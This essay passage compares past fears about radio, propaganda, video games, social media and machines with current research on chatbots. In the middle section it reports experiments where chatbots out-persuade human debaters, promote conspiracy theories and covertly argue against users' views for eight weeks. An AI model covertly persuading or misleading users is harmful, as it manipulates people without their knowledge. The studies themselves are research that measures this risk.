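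The ratings survey is better evidence because it took place during the broadcast. Freethink reports that the C. E. Hooper company telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found only 2% listening to Welles. A popular ventriloquist, Edgar Bergen, was on another network at the same time. According to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*, journalists at the *Long Island Daily Press* called fifty people when the newspaper's telephones started ringing. Four had the play on, and none of them was upset. Some newspapers in Chicago, Salt Lake City and elsewhere reported that they could find no panic locally.

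In 2013 two media historians, Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, used evidence of this kind in *Slate* to argue that "almost nobody was fooled". They blamed newspapers for the story of a mass panic. Radio was taking the papers' advertising, and PBS reported that they think the papers used the broadcast to show that radio was an untrustworthy source of news. Schwartz doubts this motive, because newspaper circulations had risen along with radio's popularity.

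Their case doesn't depend on the motive, though. In Big Think's interview *Halloween's Media Myth*, the media historian W. Joseph Campbell points out that the papers dropped the story after a day or two and that nobody died or was seriously injured. Mass hysteria across the country would have given reporters enough material for weeks.

Some of the testimony on this side comes from interested parties. Frank Stanton, then a young CBS executive, later recalled that most people never heard the play and that those who did took it as a prank. But the federal regulator was investigating CBS, and the network badly needed this to be true. *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* recounts that Stanton was worried enough that night to leave home for the office, where he had to push through hallways full of reporters and police.

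"Almost nobody" may also be a little too strong. The United States had about 130 million people in 1938, so an audience of 2% would have been 2.6 million. If one listener in ten believed the bulletins for a few minutes, about a quarter of a million people were badly frightened. That would be enough to jam the switchboards of police stations and newspapers, but it is only about 0.2% of the population.

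Within days, the columnist Dorothy Thompson used the exaggerated story to argue that Welles had shown how easily a demagogue could sway the masses by radio. The play did not show this, but Thompson had good reason to worry about demagogues using radio.

### Propaganda in Germany and Rwanda

The effects of propaganda are hard to measure because people choose what to listen to. If Nazi voters listened to more Nazi speeches, the speeches may have converted them, or they may have tuned in because they were already Nazis. Economists get around this by comparing places instead of listeners. A village's radio reception depends partly on its distance from the transmitter and on the hills in between, which have little to do with the village's politics.

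*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares German districts with better and worse radio reception. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government used radio for political news that favoured its own side, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of radio. By the election of 5 March, five weeks later, radio was instead winning the Nazis votes. It later helped them recruit party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

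The anti-Semitic broadcasts had the most effect in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where that history was weak. This suggests that the propaganda mobilised people who already partly agreed with it and did much less to convert others.

The most disturbing case is Rwanda, where Hutu hardliners set up the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. Its mixture of pop music, gossip and phone-ins soon made it the most popular in the country. After the assassination of President Juvénal Habyarimana in April 1994, its presenters called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority and sometimes told listeners where to find particular people. At least 500,000 Tutsis were killed in about three months. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders.

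Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the killing RTLM caused. The study used the positions of the station's transmitters and a computer model of Rwanda's hilly terrain to calculate how much of each village could receive it, then compared this with the number of people prosecuted for violence in each village, about 509,000 in all. Villages with one standard deviation more coverage had 12 to 13% more participation in the violence. The study estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so the result was not simply due to places with radio being more violent.

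The increase was greatest in organised militia violence, of which the station accounted for nearly a third. Most of this violence came from villages *near* those with good reception. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that these spillovers drew about 16,000 more people into militia violence, compared with 6,000 from direct exposure. The broadcasts probably won over a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

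In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) is sceptical of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, which measured where a signal reached rather than who listened. Rwandans took radios to work, often on hillsides where reception was better than at home, and listened together in bars and markets. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told everybody what he had heard. When another researcher analysed the data for communes, which are larger than villages, the link between coverage and killing was no longer significant. Danning also removed radio reception from the study's statistical model and found that it predicted the number of prosecutions just as well.

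The political scientist Scott Straus found similar evidence in interviews with 210 convicted perpetrators, most of whom said that people in their own area had mobilised them. He adds that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing was over.

These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 10%, but weaker reasons to think that the true figure is zero. If reception is only a rough guide to listening, the estimated effect would normally be too small. One would also expect local recruitment if the station worked mainly through local leaders. Danning grants that the estimate is fairly modest and that most researchers who interviewed perpetrators think radio had at least some effect, and in a genocide even a small effect could easily mean thousands of deaths.

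### Chatbots against professional persuaders

The corresponding fear about AI is that governments, campaigns or the systems themselves will use conversation to change what people believe. A chatbot has an advantage over a broadcaster because it can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with a chatbot moved people's political views 41 to 52% further than a fixed message written by the same model.

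The toughest test so far comes from researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human trying to persuade them. The conversations usually lasted about 15 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

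The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, 4.7 for ordinary members of the public and about 13 for the AI models. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by about four points.

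AI seems to persuade people better than human debaters do because it says more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how far opinion moved, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

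In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it. They were far worse at promoting conspiracy theories when instructed to use only accurate information, but a propagandist would leave out that instruction.

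The AI also increased donations. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus, which they could keep or donate to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21p more than the control group, and people who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity gave 7p more.

But most of the effect wears off. When the researchers followed up with participants in the political experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was any effect on a new decision about donating. The 2025 study found that more than a third of the effect remained after one month, so the decline seems to continue after the first month.

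### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, people had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

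Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. The single open conversation moved it by 21.

The most natural explanation is that people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, so the covert version had few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. The result might be different for subjects people raise every day, such as their health or marriage. Even a one-point effect can matter, since some elections are decided by less.

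Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the same point about attention in general, that getting people to listen is much harder than persuading them once they do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that a technology this persuasive, available to every campaign and intelligence agency, should have left visible traces by now, and finds none. This is fair evidence against a huge effect, though quiet persuasion is hard to detect and the tools are new. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages before the November 2026 midterms, in some cases to persuade voters.

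### Which radio alarm fits

The covert experiment is most like the invasion broadcast. In 1938 commentators assumed that a convincing programme must have convinced the country, though 98% of the households in the ratings survey weren't listening. A persuasive chatbot likewise does little if the subject rarely comes up. Neither this experiment nor the contest with the debaters is evidence about children who can't stop talking to a chatbot. The fear about these children is much closer to Preston's, and the kind of evidence Preston used won't settle it either.

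Hackenburg and colleagues' results belong with the propaganda studies, since both found real effects on people who heard the message. RTLM seems to have done much of its damage through a small number of listeners who were ready to act and could recruit others. An experiment that reports the average change among thousands of strangers could miss an effect like that completely. But unlike the chatbots in these experiments, RTLM had government backing in a country at war, where most people got their news only from the radio. It also promised killers that nobody would punish them.

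In Germany, radio had held back the Nazi vote before Hitler took office. Five weeks after he did, the same transmitters were increasing it, because his government now decided what they broadcast. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI companies, which can choose the positions their models will produce arguments for. A company could change this overnight for all its users, and the change would be harder to notice than in 1933, when anyone with a radio could hear what the government was telling everyone else.

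## Video games and social media: what decades of measurement found

Mary Preston could not show whether radio serials had made children nervous or nervous children had turned to the radio. With violent video games, psychologists ran the experiments that nobody had run for radio. Since the 1980s they have randomly assigned people to violent or harmless games, followed children for years, and repeatedly pooled the results. No other fear about media has been tested as much. The effect on aggression turned out to be very small at most, and there is no good evidence of an effect on violent crime. Experiments have found small but real harms from social media, which for a while had looked like a similar case. Whether it harms children is still disputed.

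### From the Senate hearings to the Supreme Court

In December 1993 the American senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which the winner of a fight could tear out the loser's spine. To avoid legislation, the industry set up its own ratings board the next year. Alarm returned in April 1999 after two students murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado. Both had been keen players of the shooting game *Doom*, and many people blamed it. The link was as weak as the one between *Werther* and the suicides of people found with a copy, since millions of boys who never hurt anyone also played *Doom*.

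In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent games to minors, and the industry sued. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) struck the law down. Because games are a form of speech, California had to show that the ban served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. The court held that the psychological studies "do not prove" that violent games make minors act aggressively. In its view, they showed at best a correlation between violent games and tiny effects, such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after playing. The court also rejected California's argument that games were a special case because the player takes part in the violence and decides how it ends.

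Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion reviewed earlier scares over dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books, so the argument from past panics has already played a part in a constitutional case. But the ruling was about the government's burden of proof, which is heavy when it restricts speech, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) stressed in a commentary. The vote was 7–2, and Teaching American History's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* notes that the dissenters disputed Scalia's reading of the science.

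### How large the effect is

Much of the scientific dispute is about the size of a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. Suppose researchers rank teenagers by how much they play violent games and by how aggressive they are. If *r* is 0, half of the teenagers in the top half for play will also be in the top half for aggression. That share rises to about 52% if *r* is 0.06 and about 57% if *r* is 0.21.

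The figure of 0.21 comes from the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues, who pooled studies with more than 130,000 participants in *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010). They called violent games a "causal risk factor" for aggressive behaviour. They theorised that repeated exposure makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily, and that these thoughts shape how people act over time. *Video games do affect social outcomes* (2014), a second review, pooled 98 studies and reached almost the same estimate, 0.19.

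Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University in Florida, has been Anderson's most persistent critic. He complained that most of the studies used college students and poorly standardised measures, so they were weak evidence about harm to children. His own review of 101 studies of children and adolescents, *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015), found a correlation of 0.06 between video games and aggression.

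By then the two camps were mostly arguing over old data. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, collected new data from 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. They *preregistered* the study, committing to their measures and analysis in advance so that they could not search the results for a combination that gave the result they wanted. The teenagers named the games they had played most in the past month, the researchers used official age ratings to classify which were violent, and a parent or carer reported how often the teenager fought, bullied or lost their temper. Earlier studies had often relied on the teenagers for all of this information.

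The correlation was 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.10, far below the 0.21 that Przybylski and Weinstein had set out to test. That figure is adjusted for how aggressive the teenagers said they were. If games had made them more aggressive in general, the adjustment would hide part of the effect. Without any adjustment, the correlation was 0.08, still well below 0.21.

The best evidence on children comes from studies that survey the same children repeatedly, because a single survey cannot show whether the gaming or the aggression came first. Dartmouth's *Children’s Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018) describes a review of 24 such studies, with over 17,000 participants, which found that violent play predicted more physical aggression later, with an effect of about 0.08. Ferguson replied in Scientific American that this would explain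 less than 1% of the variation in aggression among teenagers, even if games were the cause.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, analysed 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found an effect of 0.059. The effect was smaller in studies that followed children for longer, the opposite of what one would expect if harm built up over time. In the studies with the most safeguards, such as standard measures and more than one informant, it was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. Papers that cited no studies against their own hypothesis reported an average effect of 0.114, compared with 0.032 for the rest.

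The rival reviews agree more than their tone suggests. Two Harvard researchers, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele, reanalysed three of them in 2019 and concluded that all three pointed to consistent but small harmful effects. The Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* summarises their view that much of the dispute had been over how to interpret the same results.

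### Noise blasts and iced water

The early experiments found so much more partly because they measured substitutes for violence, since researchers cannot let people hit each other in a laboratory. The most popular substitute is the competitive reaction time task. A volunteer is told that they are playing a game of reflexes against someone in another room, and that the winner of each round gives the loser a blast of noise. There is no opponent, and a computer decides who wins. Researchers treat louder or longer blasts from the volunteer as more aggressive.

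The first problem is how to turn the blasts into a score. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 methods in the literature. Some researchers used only the first blast, others averaged 25 rounds, and others multiplied loudness by the square root of duration or counted only the loudest settings. In a well-known experiment from 2000, Anderson and a colleague calculated four scores, found no significant difference on three of them, and still wrote of a "convergence of findings". When Elson and colleagues applied the published methods to data from three experiments, the same data could show an effect or no effect, depending on the method. In 2019 Przybylski and Weinstein cited a count of more than 155 scoring methods in some 125 papers. A researcher with that many options can find an effect by accident.

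Experiments also typically compared a shooting game such as *Doom* with a slow puzzle game such as *Myst*, which differ in speed, difficulty and competition as well as in violence. *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* (Hilgard et al., 2019) avoided this problem by using two versions of *Doom II* that played identically. In one, the player shot aliens, who exploded into gore, and in the other he used a gadget like a remote control to send lost aliens home. After 15 minutes, each player learned that a supposed partner had called his essay the stupidest thing he had ever read. The player then chose how long this partner should hold a hand in iced water.

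Among the 275 men in the final analysis, the violence of the game made no difference to the times they chose. The iced-water test does seem to have measured something, because the men who were more annoyed by the insult chose longer times. The researchers had started with 446 men but had to drop 114, about a quarter, who had guessed what the experiment was about. Some of the aggression in older experiments may therefore have come from students doing what they thought the psychologist wanted.

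Experiments that found no effect were also less likely to be published. Hilgard and two colleagues corrected Anderson's data for this and concluded in *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* that the short-term effects on aggressive feelings and behaviour had been "badly overestimated by bias". Anderson's side accepted that selective publication had distorted the record but thought the true effects were only modestly smaller.

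Even a real effect in the laboratory might not last long. Half the experiments in the main reviews had people play for 15 minutes or less, and most tested them straight afterwards. To look for longer-term effects, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, recruited 90 adults who rarely played games and had them play the violent *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful *The Sims 3* or nothing for two months. The violent group averaged 35 hours of play. There were no significant changes on 52 measures of aggression, empathy, mood and other outcomes, either straight after the two months or two months later. With about 25 people left in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

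### Aggression and violence

In 2015 an American Psychological Association (APA) task force linked violent games to aggression but found too little evidence to say whether the link extended to criminal violence, according to PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015). Politicians kept citing the APA after mass shootings, so in March 2020 it issued a new resolution that distinguished aggression from violence. The APA described a "small, reliable association" between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, according to Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*, but said there was "insufficient scientific evidence" that games cause violent behaviour.

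People then misread the resolution in the other direction. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reported that the APA had reaffirmed that there was *no* causal link, a much stronger claim than that the evidence is insufficient. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) objects to this kind of misreading. Still, crime figures do not support the old fear. Arrests of American minors for violent crime peaked in the mid-1990s and fell by more than half over the next twenty years, while games became more popular and more graphic. Many other things changed in those years, so games may still have had a small effect, but the wave of violence that people predicted after Columbine did not happen.

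It is still unclear whether a correlation of 0.06 or 0.08 reflects an effect of games or only the imperfect measurement of everything else that makes a child aggressive. Johannes et al. (2022) point out that most studies have never measured how much people play. Researchers also disagree about how small an effect must be before it no longer matters. Drummond and colleagues set the threshold at 0.10, while one reviewer of their paper wanted it as low as 0.04 and another as high as 0.2. Nearly half of the girls and two-thirds of the boys in the British survey had played a violent game in the past month, so even a tiny effect, if real, would affect many people. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (2019), which defends the case for harm, reasonably points out that when an effect is not large, some studies will miss it.

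### Social media: was "panic" said too early?

Around 2012, depression rates began to rise among American teenagers, especially girls. Smartphones and social media were spreading at the same time, and many people saw a connection. Others thought the alarm was another moral panic. *Social media and moral panics* (2020) groups it with earlier ones over penny dreadfuls, pinball machines, comic books and "video nasties", but adds that social media also make panics of every kind more likely.

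The best-known evidence for calling it a panic is Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), which used surveys of 355,358 teenagers in Britain and the United States. As with the noise blasts, a researcher could analyse these surveys in thousands of defensible ways, so Orben and Przybylski ran the whole range of analyses and looked at the overall pattern. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06, the same as Ferguson's figure for games. Eating potatoes regularly had nearly as strong a negative link with well-being, and wearing glasses had a stronger one.

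Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, replied that this average lumped social media together with television and games, and girls together with boys. When Haidt, Jean Twenge and others reran the analysis in 2022 for girls and social media alone, the correlation was roughly 0.15 to 0.2. Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) adds that a study of individuals can miss effects on a group. If all of a girl's friends have moved their social life onto Instagram, she may be worse off whether or not she has an account.

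The first objection is fair, but a correlation of 0.2 settles little. Simple surveys found a correlation of that size between games and aggression, and it shrank to less than half of that in studies that followed children over time. Unhappiness may also lead girls to spend more time online. For social media, though, there is better evidence than surveys.

Some of the evidence comes from Facebook's early history, when the site opened to one American college after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared students at colleges that had just gained access with students at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 of a standard deviation, or roughly a fifth of the harm done by losing a job. Because a whole campus joined at about the same time, this estimate includes some of the group effects Haidt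 has in mind.

For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues paid more than 35,000 users to leave one of the platforms for either one week or six before the 2020 American election. People who left Facebook for six weeks felt better by 0.06 of a standard deviation than people who left for one, and for Instagram the gain was 0.04. A gain of 0.06 would move a person from the middle of the population to just above the 52nd percentile. The effect is small, but it comes from a large randomised experiment in ordinary life, and no one has run a comparable experiment on violent games.

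None of this research randomised children, and the newest studies that follow children over time disagree. Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 Americans from the age of 9 or 10. When children used social media more than they usually did, their symptoms of depression tended to be higher a year later, but more symptoms did not predict more use. Researchers at the University of Manchester (2026) followed 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 and found that heavier use did not lead to more anxiety or depression the next year. A trial for about 4,000 pupils in Bradford, announced in January 2026 and co-led by Orben, should be more decisive. It restricts social media for entire year groups so that friends cut down together.

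Governments have not waited for conclusive evidence. On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring the main social media platforms to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, and by mid-January 2026 the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure shows that the law affected the platforms, but it doesn't measure whether children are happier.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had misled the public about its platforms' safety for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. *Brown* concerned whether a state could restrict speech, but the Los Angeles lawsuit attacked design features such as endless scrolling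 and autoplay, which helped it get past the companies' free-speech defence. The Los Angeles verdict was about one young woman, so it does not show the average effect on teenagers, and the New Mexico case largely involved sexual predators, a danger that surveys of well-being barely measure.

It has not been proven that social media explain most of the rise in teenage depression. Effects as small as those in the experiments could not explain it unless children are much more vulnerable than adults or the group effects are large. But it was premature to call this fear a panic in 2019. That judgment was based on an average correlation close to zero, and particular products can still harm particular users when the average correlation is that small.

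### Why the research keeps starting again

In her paper on technology panics, Orben asks why psychologists still have so little to offer when a new medium appears, after a century of studying media and children. She attributes this to a four-stage cycle. She is sometimes quoted as though she thought all fears about new technology were empty, but the paper doesn't argue that.

In the first stage, *panic creation*, people assume a technology affects everyone in the same way and link it to their existing worries about young people. In the second, *political outsourcing*, politicians benefit from defending children against an industry, but give scientists the job of finding answers, along with money and prestige. Politicians can also benefit from having something new to blame. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, and restrictions followed. Youth aggression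 remained a problem, and people later blamed television and then video games.

Orben calls the third stage *wheel reinvention*. Researchers begin by asking whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. After some years they notice that the answer depends on the child and the content, and later that troubled children also seek the technology out. These findings are useful, but the researchers were funded to solve a practical problem and have no general theory to add them to. When the next technology arrives, they return to the first question. One researcher complained as early as 1951 that "we seem to go through the same stages".

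In the final stage, *no progress; new panic*, the evidence arrives too late to guide policy, and people begin to panic about a newer technology. Meanwhile, fear of the old one fades for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) found that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

If alarms fade because people get used to a technology, the fading is poor evidence that an alarm was wrong, which weakens the case for using the cycle to dismiss a fear. Orben expects that some technology will eventually prove harmful, and worries that the present system would detect the harm too late, when everyone already depended on the technology. She considers the precautionary principle too extreme, and instead wants governments to act early on incomplete evidence, then monitor the results and correct the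 policy. She also wants researchers to study one distinctive use of a technology at a time, specify the people and period they mean, and state how large the effect is.

### Chatbots: the first measurements

Some research on chatbots is already repeating the weaknesses of earlier studies. Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found that those who used AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Like Preston's survey, this one treats the technology as a single thing and cannot show whether the use or the symptoms came first.

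Experiments on chatbots have come much sooner than they did for games. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, assigning them to text or one of two voices and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. The differences between these groups were mostly small. People who used it more were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of having one.

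Other experiments did compare chatbots with something else, and their results depend on how long they lasted. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos, but this was mostly relief right after a conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025) reports a longer trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with a chatbot for 20 minutes. Three-quarters of that group later said they had followed its advice, but after two to three weeks their well-being was no higher than that of people who had chatted with it about hobbies.

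Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend. Over a month, people came to enjoy the friendlier versions less, yet grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health did not improve. This is the most worrying of the average results, because wanting something more while enjoying it less is a sign of dependence, and a company that measures success by how often people return would not see the drop in enjoyment.

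A chatbot built for treatment can do better. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or signs of an eating disorder. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used the chatbot, much more than in those on a waiting list. Clinical staff monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard that teenagers using companion apps don't have.

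The effects on learning depend even more on the design. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which they took alone. A second version, which gave hints from teachers instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores. Shen and Tamkin (2026), at Anthropic, found a similar loss among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

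Pupils have gained from AI systems designed to teach. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 physics students at Harvard learned about twice as much from a carefully prepared AI tutor as from a good interactive class, and in less time. In a 2025 trial by Google and the education company Eedi, 165 pupils at British schools got help from either a human tutor or an AI whose messages a human tutor checked. The AI group solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for the group with only a human tutor.

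These education studies come close to what Orben asked for. They compare particular uses, test identifiable groups of learners, and report how large the difference was. A parent or a school can act on the finding that hints help learners and ready answers hurt them, but could not act on the finding that "screen time" correlates with unhappiness at 0.06. Research on companionship is further from what Orben asked for. Its trials have mostly enrolled healthy adults and lasted a month at most, so they cannot show what happens to children who grow up with an artificial friend. They are also far too small to detect the rare deaths and delusions that have led to lawsuits, and most of them tested models that the companies have since replaced.

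## Machines and jobs: from the Luddites to AI

People feared novels, radio and games for what they might do to the mind, but feared looms, telephone exchanges and robots for what they might do to wages. The fear of machines has always contained two predictions. One is that machines will leave a large part of the population permanently without work, which has not happened so far. The other is that a machine will ruin the people whose work it takes over, which has happened many times. Higgins's remark that fears for jobs have "usually" been misplaced is true of mass unemployment, but hand-loom weavers and telephone operators had good reason to fear for their jobs.

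### The Luddites

The Luddites, whose name now describes anyone who dislikes technology, were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They signed their threatening letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where stocking knitters had used knitting frames for generations. The knitters objected to employers who made cheap stockings by cutting up wide sheets of knitted cloth, hired people who had served no apprenticeship, and lowered piece rates. They did not object to the frame itself, and they often smashed only those employers' frames.

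Elsewhere, workers objected to the machines themselves. Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted to keep out the shearing frame, which needed far fewer skilled men. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used steam-powered looms.

Trade unions were illegal, bread was expensive and the war with Napoleon had damaged exports. The historian Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking under these conditions as "collective bargaining by riot". In 1812 the knitters also petitioned Parliament for a bill to regulate their trade. The bill passed the House of Commons but failed in the Lords.

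Parliament responded by making frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, over the objections of Lord Byron, who used his first speech in the Lords to defend the knitters. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. The Luddites had said that employers would use machines to cut their pay and replace skilled workers with lower-paid ones, and for many of them this was correct. They had not predicted that work itself would end.

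### The weavers and Engels' pause

Hand-loom weavers at first gained from machinery. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, so demand for weavers rose sharply, and Britain had nearly a quarter of a million of them around 1810 to 1820. Then their pay collapsed. According to an often-quoted series for Bolton, a weaver's weekly earnings fell from about 25 shillings in 1805 to 9 in 1820 and five and a half in 1830. Food prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so weavers lost less purchasing power than the drop in wages implies, but the loss was still severe.

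The power loom caused only part of the fall. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, by which time much of the fall had already happened. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up, including soldiers home from the war. But by 1833 the number of power looms had reached about 100,000, which removed any chance of recovery. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how fewer power-loom workers, on lower wages and in dangerous conditions, replaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers who had few other options. A royal commission in 1841 advised the remaining weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

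In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) looked beyond the weavers to British workers in general, comparing output per worker with the average *real wage*, meaning what a wage can buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the period of near-stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class just as that period was ending.

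The gains went mainly to the owners of capital, whose share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. In Allen's model, new technology made capital more valuable, so profits rose first. Owners then saved and invested part of those profits, and wages caught up once investment reached the level the technology required.

Other historians dispute this. Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, which would make workers the winners. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts accepts that the buying power of wages lagged behind output, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Measured against the price of what workers made, wages roughly kept pace with productivity, but what workers bought had become more expensive in comparison.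 Crafts adds that technical progress in this period was modest by later standards, and that economists must look elsewhere for an example of rapid labour-saving progress hurting workers.

Neither Allen's nor Crafts's reading of the Industrial Revolution is very reassuring about AI. Allen's implies that a technology can enrich a country for two generations before most workers see much of the gain, while Crafts's implies that the Industrial Revolution was too slow to show what a very fast labour-saving technology would do.

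### The 1930s and the 1960s

Intellectuals predicted mass unemployment more often than machine-breakers did. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes told readers they would soon hear a lot about a new disease, *technological unemployment*. He defined it as unemployment caused by ways of saving labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". Keynes considered it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought that within a century living standards would be four to eight times higher and people might work fifteen hours a week. Living standards have risen about as much as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less.

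By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and many people blamed machines. In 1938 Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that technological unemployment was a myth for industry as a whole, because new industries and lower prices created work. He admitted that it could be a very serious problem in a town whose mill had closed. Mass unemployment ended when the government's wartime spending made up for the lack of spending in the 1930s. By 1944 fewer than 2% of American workers were unemployed, even though factories were more efficient than in 1933.

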